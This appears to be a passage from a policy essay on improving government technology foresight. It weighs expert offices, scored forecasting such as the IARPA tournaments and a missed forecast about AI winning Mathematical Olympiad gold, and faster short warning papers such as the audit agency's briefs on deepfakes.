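Some proposals would add expertise. The Ash Center wants Congress to build a modern technology assessment office. A 2019 study by the National Academy of Public Administration instead recommended strengthening the audit agency and the Congressional Research Service, and adding a science adviser for Congress. Washington suggested that New Zealand produce one shared analysis of major trends before departments chose their subjects, which might have exposed the gap on AI. McGuinness, Dennis and Skilling wanted the government to define in advance what makes a briefing successful and use feedback to improve later ones. These ideas are plausible, but nobody has tested whether they lead to earlier warnings.

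Better evidence supports scored forecasts. Officials would attach a probability and a deadline to each warning, and someone else would check the results. Between 2011 and 2015 an American intelligence research agency, IARPA, ran forecasting tournaments on world events. The winning team found that a short training course, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together all improved accuracy. Britain's government has run an internal forecasting platform since 2020, though outsiders cannot see its full record.

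Most of IARPA's questions had answers within about a year, while foresight reports look ahead ten years or more. Good forecasters can also be slow to expect a sudden advance. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. Scoring would not have prevented this mistake, but it revealed it within three years. A forecast that blockchain will become "more embedded" is too vague to score.

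Faster updates would address the delay built into the cycle. A law could let a foresight body publish a two-page warning at any time and require it to review its list of risks every year. The American audit agency began issuing two-page papers on new technologies in 2019. Even so, its February 2020 paper on deepfakes, realistic fake videos made with AI, came out eight months after a House committee held a hearing on them. Critics first complained that OTA wrote too many short papers, and later that it spent too much time on long ones.
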